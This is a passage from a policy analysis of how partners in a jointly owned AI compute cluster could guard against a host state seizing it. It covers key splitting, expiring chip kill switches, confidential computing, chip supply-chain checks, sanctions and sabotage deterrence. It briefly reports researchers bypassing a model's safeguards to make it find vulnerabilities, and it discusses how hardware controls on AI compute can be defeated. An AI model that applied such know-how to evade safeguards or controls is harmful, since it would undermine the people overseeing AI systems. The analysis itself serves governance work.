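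The protection also depends on what each site holds. If every site has the software and a full copy of the weights, the remaining partners can carry on after a seizure, but so can the host. If each site holds only part of the system, a host gains less by seizing its site, but a quarrel with one host could stop everyone's work. Partners could get most of both benefits by keeping a complete encrypted backup at every site, as long as no host could decrypt its own.

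### Kill switches that work by expiry

The most obvious kill switch would send the chips a signal to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send such a signal to chips that are shielded and disconnected from the internet. He proposes chips that stop by themselves unless someone keeps renewing their permission:

1. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the key holders.
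2. If they want the chip to keep running, they sign the number with a secret key and send back the result, called a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the chip's allowance.
4. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs.

Each licence works for only one random number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on every chip, and 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

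After a seizure, the other partners would stop signing licences, and the host could use only the allowance that was left. If a host with half the cluster and no usable weights needed six months of training to replace the joint model, a week's remaining allowance would cover about 4% of that run, while three months' allowance would cover half. Shorter licences therefore limit the host more, but they also increase the risk that a broken cable halts the project. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs.

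Petrie designed the system mainly to guard against a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. A joint cluster would face what he treats as a more ambitious case, a government openly trying to unlock chips in its possession.

### Six approvals or nine

Forethought's proposal would require six of the project's nine founding countries, or two-thirds, to sign before the weights could be unlocked. Each founder would count once, unlike in the project's ordinary votes, so New Zealand's consent would matter as much as that of the United States. The United States would need five other founders to release the weights, and any four founders could block a release.

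If an action needs approval from k of n partners, it takes n − k + 1 partners to block it. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) If all nine of nine partners must approve, any one of them can halt the project.

The table shows what each rule would mean for nine partners. The last two columns use invented probabilities. In one, each partner approves a reasonable request 90% of the time. In the other, the host has its own key and a 20% chance of getting each of the other eight keys by pressure, bribery or theft.

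| Approvals needed | Partners who can block | Chance that a reasonable request passes | Chance that the host gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 94.7% | 0.12% |
| 8 | 2 | 77.5% | 0.008% |
| 9 | 1 | 38.7% | 0.0003% |

Requiring nine approvals instead of six makes an improper release almost impossible, but it also blocks more than half of reasonable requests. The calculation assumes that partners act independently, so it may understate the host's power. The United States could pressure all eight allies at once, and if one gave in, others might follow.

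A partner with a veto may also use it to bargain. Suppose a halt would cost the other eight partners a total of 50. A single holdout could then demand almost 50 for its signature, even if it had no objection to the request. If only six of the nine approvals were needed, the others could go ahead without any three partners. Four could still hold out, but they would have to agree on their demands and stay together. Raising k, the number of approvals required, therefore gives more protection against seizure but lets a smaller group hold out, and no choice of k avoids this tradeoff.

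The same arithmetic applies to kill switches. If the chips need approval from six of the nine founders to keep running, any four can stop them by refusing. A switch that one founder can use alone has the same effect as requiring all nine approvals. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding members access to the switches, but does not say whether one could act alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the whole project, which the United States seems unlikely to accept.

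In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers politics the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely, because many states would refuse to give anyone that power over them. Some proposals would share the power among several countries, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Partners could also set different thresholds for different actions, such as five approvals to keep the cluster running and seven to release a copy of the weights. That would make everyday blackmail harder, but stopping a host's chips would require five partners to refuse, rather than four.

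### Weights in storage

Partners can lock a stored model by encrypting the file and splitting the key between them. Suppose the key is 42. One partner gets a random number, say 77, and the other gets 65. They recover the key by adding the two numbers and keeping the last two digits of the sum, 142. Either number alone is compatible with every possible two-digit key, so it reveals nothing about the real one. Keys used in practice are much longer but can be split in the same way.

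A rule of six out of nine needs a different method. Two points determine a straight line, and six points determine a curve given by a fifth-degree polynomial. Each founder receives one point on a curve, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve. Five cannot, because a suitable curve runs through their points for every possible key. (The real calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around, as the last two digits did in the first example.)

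This constrains even a host that holds the building, as long as it cannot get five more shares. The host would have the encrypted file and one share, which is useless on its own, and owning the disks would not help it break the encryption. Forethought's plan includes divided weights only "if technically feasible", and for storage they already are.

### Weights in use

To answer a question, a chip has to multiply numbers derived from the question by the model's weights, which normally requires the weights to be readable. Once six founders approve the model's use, a readable copy exists somewhere in the running system. If the host seizes the building then, the divided key no longer protects that copy.

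*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that training a model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. It recommends giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. In a joint cluster, this would also limit copying by a minority partner's engineers, but a host that controls the computers could change the permissions.

Cryptographic methods can run a model without assembling a readable copy of its weights or the data. In *SecureRouter* (2026), for example, a user and a model provider each hold shares of both and compute on the shares directly. The system assumes that both sides follow the procedure, even if they try to learn each other's secrets, but a host that has just broken a treaty may not follow it.

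*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a way to calculate with encrypted numbers. Several sites each hold one share of the decryption key, and all of them must help decrypt a result, so any one of them can stop the work. In a test on a small statistical model of lymphoma patients, the answers differed from those of an ordinary calculation by less than two trillionths. But a frontier model is vastly larger, and calculating this way is much slower than ordinary computing. The paper does not show that the method would be practical for a frontier cluster.

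### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is closer to practical use. It makes the weights readable only inside a protected part of the hardware. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware's signature, then issues a signed report of what it is running. If the partners are satisfied with the report, they send their shares of the decryption key to the protected area. The building's operator should then see only encrypted data going in and out.

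In April 2026, Ansari still described the lack of support for many chips at once as the central limitation. The technology has since advanced, and NVIDIA says its Rubin platform has the first protected environment that covers a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts the connections among its 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 central processors. NVIDIA now says the rack is in full production.

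These are the manufacturer's claims, and they cover one rack. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need almost 1,400 racks, and training a frontier model would also require protected connections between them. Confidential computing is therefore probably closer to being able to protect a finished model while it runs than to protect a frontier model during training.

Partners could share control through a secure enclave, which is a protected computing area. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied secret biology questions. They put both in an enclave, and each side could approve or deny every calculation. The evaluation took less than two hours. Two-of-two approval worked in this trial, but it was a short test between willing parties, and using it with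 the largest models would take more work.

Confidential computing mainly protects customers from cloud companies. A cloud company that took its machines apart to steal a customer's data would risk its business, while a host state might think the weights were worth the effort. Ansari cites a RAND report that says current security features do not protect a GPU's operation from physical attack. An industry consortium generally considers sophisticated physical attacks beyond what these systems can resist. A host with the machines, specialised laboratories and plenty of time might still fail, but its former partners could not rely on that.

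### Chips that run only approved work

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside the same tamper-resistant enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would check work against a set of rules and block anything that broke them. In the basic version of their proposal, a small group of states must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and the chips then lock unless the states have signed an update or an extension.

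A joint cluster might have a rule that its chips run only jobs that six partners have signed. Another rule might be that model weights can never move to a chip outside the approved group. The first rule would constrain the host, and the second would also stop a minority partner from copying the model to a data centre at home, if the hardware worked.

Signatures show who approved a job but not what someone will do with its results. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system, which can help people repair the system or attack it. A partner could therefore get approval for defensive work and secretly use the results for an attack.

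Expiry dates also create an opportunity for blackmail. A partner that had freed its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and let everyone else's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some of the states extend the current rules while they all argue about new ones. In the simplest version, one signature is enough for an extension. But if the current rules let a host run jobs without its partners' approval, the host could seize the building and keep extending those rules by itself. If an extension took five signatures out of nine, the host would need four allies.

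### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates how close various controls are to practical use. The table gives the ratings most relevant to a joint cluster and adds what a host could do about each control after openly seizing the cluster.

| Control | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | After an open seizure by the host |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Ready now | The host can expel the inspectors |
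| Signed reports from existing commercial chips | Near-term | The partners can withhold keys, but the host has the machines |
| Signed reports that could withstand a hostile state | Needs research and development | The same, with stronger hardware |
| Off-switches inside the chips | Needs research and development | The chips stop unless the host defeats the hardware |
| Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative, with no prototype | The host lacks the signatures unless it defeats the hardware |

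Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop this kind of hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely. If they started in late 2026, it would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. A joint cluster might have it earlier, because the partners would only have to equip their own sites. If they built the cluster before the hardware was ready, they would have to rely on weaker chips or replace them later.

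Ansari thinks designers should aim to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections, rather than try to build hardware that nobody can ever break. The risk of exposure could deter a host from using the cluster secretly, but it would do little against a host that had already taken over the building openly.

Hardware can still slow such a host down. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter thousands of chips individually, so unlocking a whole data centre would be hard. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Physical possession is therefore a greater threat to the secrecy of the weights than to the off-switches. A host that extracted the weights could run the model on its own commercial chips.

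For states, Ansari worries more about a weakness that someone hides in the design or adds at the factory, because it could affect an entire production run. The United States is both the likely host in Forethought's plan and the home of NVIDIA, so the other partners would have reason to ask who had checked the chips.

### Trust between rival designers

Aarne and Petrie's first proposal is to design the security parts jointly. Engineers from each country would have to justify every choice to the others, which would make a hidden weakness harder to include. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. An international team could reuse existing open-source designs for much of the processor and software. The protective enclosure would probably need a new design, since engineers can't prove that a physical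 barrier works as rigorously as they can for a processor or software.

If the countries trusted each other too little for that, two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one would be of little use unless the other had it too. Each bloc could also build an enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the device. Duplication would also let either bloc lock the device by making its processor give the wrong output.

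Partners would also have to supervise manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras in the factories, staff from each major bloc, and equipment that can make only the approved design. Separate organisations would test the finished processors, which the factory would send to test sites at random. Buyers would also get a random selection of devices, so nobody could arrange to receive a compromised batch.

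Finally, inspectors would pick about one finished device in 1,000, test it thoroughly and photograph its circuits in detail. If a batch contains m altered chips, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.999ᵐ.

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling would catch an attempt to free a large part of the cluster from its controls, as long as the tests could recognise an altered chip. It offers almost no protection against a thief who needs one compromised device to get the weights out, because checking one chip in 100 would give only a 1% chance of finding a single altered chip. To guard against such a theft, the partners would need the other safeguards, such as supervised factories and random allocation.

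### When enforced rules fail

Enforced rules are harder to break than an agreement based on monitoring, but a partner that found a flaw in them could gain a longer lead, because everyone else's chips would stay locked. Aarne and Petrie add that this partner could then veto any change to the rules and remain the only state not bound by them.

Suppose the others notice a violation after one month. With monitoring alone, they restart that day and are a month behind. If their chips are locked and take another five months to free or replace, they are six months behind. In Aarne and Petrie's stability formula, the longer lead makes the first to defect more likely to win.

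Aarne and Petrie think monitoring would probably keep an agreement more stable, if it was enough to address the dangers that prompted the agreement. The exception is a violation that could bring total victory, or cause a catastrophe, before anyone could react. With near-real-time monitoring, such a violation might have to succeed within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025.

The voting rule also affects this danger. If all nine partners have to sign a change, the one that found the flaw can keep the other eight locked by refusing to sign. If six signatures are enough, the other eight can vote to unlock their own chips. They would still have to agree quickly, and unlocking would restart the race the rules were meant to prevent.

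## Pressure that partners can apply from outside

A host that seizes a joint cluster still has to deal with its former partners. They can refuse to sell it chips, close their markets, call their engineers home, build a rival project or attack. None of this requires security hardware that may not be ready until the 2030s, and the pressure could continue even after the host had defeated all of the cluster's security measures. But the partners would have to accept harm to themselves to harm a much stronger state.

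Forethought's 2026 plan, by MacAskill, lists what other countries could threaten if the United States set out to build AGI alone:

- Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold AI chips, the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, and other equipment. They could also sell these to China instead.
- Governments could forbid their citizens to work on AI projects based in the US.
- They could close their markets to American AI.
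- They could build their own "Airbus for AGI", and threaten to cut corners on safety or sell the model weights to China. They could also buy up chips and offer to use them only in an international project.
- Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

MacAskill suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, because his proposed treaty would require little of the United States and leave it in control of most decisions. That is plausible while countries are negotiating the treaty. After a seizure, though, the partners would be asking the US to give up sole control of the most powerful AI in the world, which it would be very unlikely to do if it did not believe the threat. MacAskill also expects American leaders who foresaw an intelligence explosion to accept much larger losses. Allies who also expected one would be more desperate, and so more likely to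 act.

### When a threat is believable

Partners who have made a threat must later decide whether to carry it out. Doing so is worthwhile if

d × L > K,

where d is how far the action lowers the defector's chance of dominance, L is what the partners would lose under that dominance, and K is the cost of acting.

Suppose the other eight founders in Forethought's plan would lose a total of 1,000 units if the US became dominant. A supply cut that lowered the chance of dominance by 10 percentage points would be worth 100 to them, so they would make it even if they lost 50 by doing so. If the US were already so far ahead that the same cut lowered the chance by only one point, it would be worth 10, and they would not make it. American leaders can make the same calculation, so they have little reason to fear a late supply cut.

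The Netherlands might also bear most of the cost, because it is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. Yet if each of the eight stands to lose an equal part of the 1,000, the early cut is worth only 12.5 to the Netherlands. The others would have to agree beforehand to compensate it.

The table gives rough judgements of each kind of pressure.

| Pressure | Before the defector has pulled ahead | After | Cost to the partners |
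|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips and machines | Slows growth but leaves installed chips running | Works only while the defector still needs imports | Their chip companies lose sales |
| Closing markets | Reduces the defector's income | Almost no effect | Their firms lose tools they rely on |
| Recalling staff | Slows research that needs people | Little effect once AI does the research | Low for governments, high for the staff |
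| Building a rival project | Strong if the project already exists | Helps if the lead is temporary | Very high, but they keep the project |
| Sabotage | Can delay the defector | Harder, because its AI can guard its networks | Retaliation |
| Military attack | Can destroy data centres | Works only if the partners' weapons still do | Possibly ruinous |

### Chips and the machines that make them

In the earlier example, the United States broke the treaty, seized its half of the cluster and ended up with 266 of the world's 400 units of computing power, or 66.5%. If it could get no more chips while everyone else's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, the American share would still be 59% after four months. The rest of the world would take about nine months to catch up. This estimate favours the partners because it assumes they would have the finished data centres and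 electricity to use new chips that quickly.

Nine months might be soon enough at today's pace of AI progress. But if that progress began to accelerate on its own, the US might by then have a decisive lead, or robots and factories that made imports unnecessary.

The cut would also have to be nearly complete. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, lists what some of the allies control: the Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Japan has a large share of chipmaking equipment. Dada argues that any one of these is fragile leverage, because new technology can make it redundant and the US might be too strong. Together they would give the allies more leverage. But Taiwan, whose factories make most of the leading chips, is not a founder in Forethought's plan, and it relies on the US for protection against China. If the founders withheld only chipmaking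 equipment, Taiwan's factories could keep making chips with the equipment they already had. Withholding memory would hurt sooner, since each new AI chip needs it, although an American company also makes some.

Selling to China would put more pressure on Washington, but it could replace one dominant power with another. The European Union has kept some freedom to make such sales. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, in late June 2026. France dropped its objections after informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines.

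### Markets and staff

American officials worry about losing customers. In 2025, according to Reiners, they relaxed controls on selling NVIDIA chips to China, arguing that a ban would give the market to Huawei. President Macron made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

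However, closing the European market would be expensive for Europe. The EU depends on outside suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, and Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most European companies put performance ahead of sovereignty. A ban would be most credible if it covered only a few AI products that had good substitutes. Even a complete ban would put little pressure on a government that expected to automate its whole economy.

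Partner governments lose less by recalling their engineers, and a recall could badly slow a project in its early months. But governments cannot easily make their citizens come home, and some engineers would prefer to stay. The host may also want the engineers to leave.

### A rival project that already exists

Former partners can respond faster if they already have chips and a research team outside the host's reach. Dada proposes that Europe raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 5% to 20% within five years, partly by hosting American companies' data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Europe would have to increase its own about 390-fold over those five years to reach 20%. American-owned data centres would help only if European governments were prepared to seize them, or if the contracts let those governments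 use the machines after the partnership broke down.

Leicht considers how a coalition of democracies could build frontier AI without the United States. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia might join at short notice, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably do so, partly because they need American security guarantees. Washington could draw members away one at a time, for instance by offering Britain huge investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He proposes that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, which would be technically simple but politically difficult.

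The United States could use the same offers to break up a coalition that was trying to punish it. The eight founders would therefore do better to commit to a response before any seizure, when the United States would have less reason to buy them off.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state watches its rivals' AI projects. If one seems to be a bid for sole control of superintelligence, the state can covertly degrade the training run, then attack the data centre's computers, and finally bomb the building.

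Rivals have a motive to sabotage an AI project because they may be at the winner's mercy if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if its builders lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers already face this threat, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

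Joint ownership provides much of that transparency, because partners know where the machines are and have staff who understand the software. If the host locks those staff out, the partners can treat that as a warning.

The weaker partners would be threatening their own protector, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites three precedents for sabotage, which are Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case, the saboteurs were either already at war with the target or much stronger than it. Of the eight founders, only the United States and Britain have nuclear weapons, and Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the Americans.

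China might therefore deter the United States more effectively than the partners could. A smaller founder would benefit from that deterrence without threatening anyone itself. But China might also see a joint cluster run by the United States and eight of its allies as a bid for dominance, and sabotage it while the partners were still cooperating.

### Detection, escalation and dispersed sites

Deterrence by sabotage depends on the partners noticing the bid in time, daring to act, and succeeding. If the chances of these are 60%, 30% and 50%, sabotage stops a bid only 9% of the time, and a defector who would otherwise have a 40% chance of winning still has a 36% chance. If each were 80%, sabotage would stop about half of all bids, and the defector's chance would fall to about 20%.

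Partners can easily notice an open seizure, but not secret research on commercial chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues write that surveillance of rival projects and deciding how much progress is too much are problems with no purely technical solution. Partners could write a clearer threshold into their treaty, such as any unapproved training run above an agreed size, but they would still have to detect the run.

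Escalation is a greater obstacle. Covert sabotage is the most believable threat because the saboteur can hope to avoid a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better surveillance and computer security could rule it out, leaving only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. They do think mutual deterrence has an advantage over racing, because it slows both sides. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that a state might still accept the risk of nuclear war if it could clearly see a rival's intelligence explosion under way.

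Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. That should make the threat of a strike more believable, which gives a host planning to defect a reason to build near cities.

A defector could also spread its machines out. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of disabling any site it hits. A defector with one site has a 70% chance of having its work stopped. If it has ten equal sites and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of disabling all of them is under 3%. On average three sites survive, and with three sites, a training run that would have taken six months on all ten takes 20 months. Dispersal therefore makes the project much harder to stop, but attacks can still delay it, which may be enough if the others can use the time to catch up. A saboteur can also attack something that all the sites share, by poisoning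 the model or damaging the factories that supply the chips.

Sabotage becomes harder once the defector has better AI than anyone else, because that AI can find intruders and repair weak software. Whether military threats still work depends on the kind of lead the defector has. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others but still has to fear nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it has no such fear. Nuclear powers could still set limits on a state with subnuclear dominance, but nobody could credibly threaten one with a strategic monopoly. AI might create such a monopoly by revealing where submarines are hiding or by making missile defence reliable.

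### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The host country can also apply pressure, and can do so quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national in the world from using either version, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

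The order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving a foreigner access to it anywhere, including inside the United States. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It gave no specific reason but cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence.

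American export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has done this fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers linked to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely authority for that directive and calls the directive's breadth unprecedented.

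Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

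American institutions got access back first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 of them, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Governments and companies abroad still had no date for regaining access. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

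If an 18-day cut-off delayed partners' research by 18 days, they would lose about 6% in algorithmic efficiency at today's pace. In Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion, the host's algorithms would become about 1.8 times as efficient in those 18 days.

### What the allies could do

Partners could do very little about the Anthropic shutdown. The European Commission said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. G7 leaders, who happened to be meeting in France that week, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models but announced no scheme. The main legal challenge that became public came from inside the US, where a legal technology company with Canadian developers sued the government (Stanciuc 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable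 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

None of this seems to have ended the suspension. In his letters, Lutnick credited talks with Anthropic, which had built a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report and promised the government earlier access to future models. He also reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026).

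Leicht concludes that no ally can rely on American frontier AI, because Washington cut its allies off without seriously considering the effect on them. Reiners agrees that the allies were not the target but thinks Europeans have overreacted. In his view, the administration used the only tool it had, and a government that wanted to coerce its allies would choose something less harmful to its own most profitable companies. He still thinks the US should guarantee access. The EU's most senior digital official made such a guarantee his main request when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but he did not get one.

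Their disagreement about motive matters less in a joint cluster, where partners would lose their computing time whether or not the host meant to hurt them. The suspension was short and allies had other models to use, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real seizure. It is better evidence of how easily a host can act, because it required only one letter to one company, with no troops, vote or public explanation. A host could send the same kind of letter to the company running a joint data centre and bar the partners' engineers from their own model.

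### Treaties, arbitration and compensation

In ordinary times, a treaty could stop the host from using export licences to cut off its partners. It could exempt the partners' staff and their share of computing time from licence requirements, and the host would write the exemption into its own law. An official who wanted to cut the partners off would then have to break that law or persuade the legislature to change it. Either would take longer than sending a letter and would warn the partners.

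A treaty can also define a breach, so that partners do not spend the first weeks after a lockout arguing over whether it was one. The partners could agree in advance that a breach ends their own duties, including any promise to supply the host with chips. The Almelo and Cardiff treaties leave this kind of question open for British military enrichment, and the partners can tolerate the ambiguity because none of them expects to dominate the others.

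Forethought's draft treaty has neither an arbitration clause nor a compensation clause, and the United States could block any vote to enforce it. An independent tribunal would at least let the other members establish a breach without American consent. The draft gives the joint organisation ownership of the models, so the tribunal's ruling could help the partners stop companies in their own countries from using a seized model.

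But a ruling doesn't by itself move any chips, and it can take years. France and Iran took 12 years after the Iranian revolution to settle their dispute over Eurodif, and Iran got its money back but no uranium. A strong state can also ignore a court. The United States walked out of the case Nicaragua brought against it at the International Court of Justice, and after losing in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the ruling.

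Compensation works better if the partners collect it beforehand. Each could place a deposit in a neutral country, which it would forfeit by defecting. The next table shows how likely success would have to be for defection to be the better choice. It uses the report's first example, in which staying in was worth 15 to a partner and a failed defection meant a loss of 100.

| Prize for defecting | No deposit | Deposit of 50, always lost | Deposit of 50 that a winner can take back |
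|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.5% | 82.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 10.5% | 15% | 14.3% |

A deposit is a strong deterrent when the prize is only the project itself, but the same deposit raises the threshold by less than five percentage points when the prize is ten times as large. To raise the threshold back to 57.5%, the partners would have to hold a deposit of almost 520, about five times the value of the project, in a country the winner could not reach.
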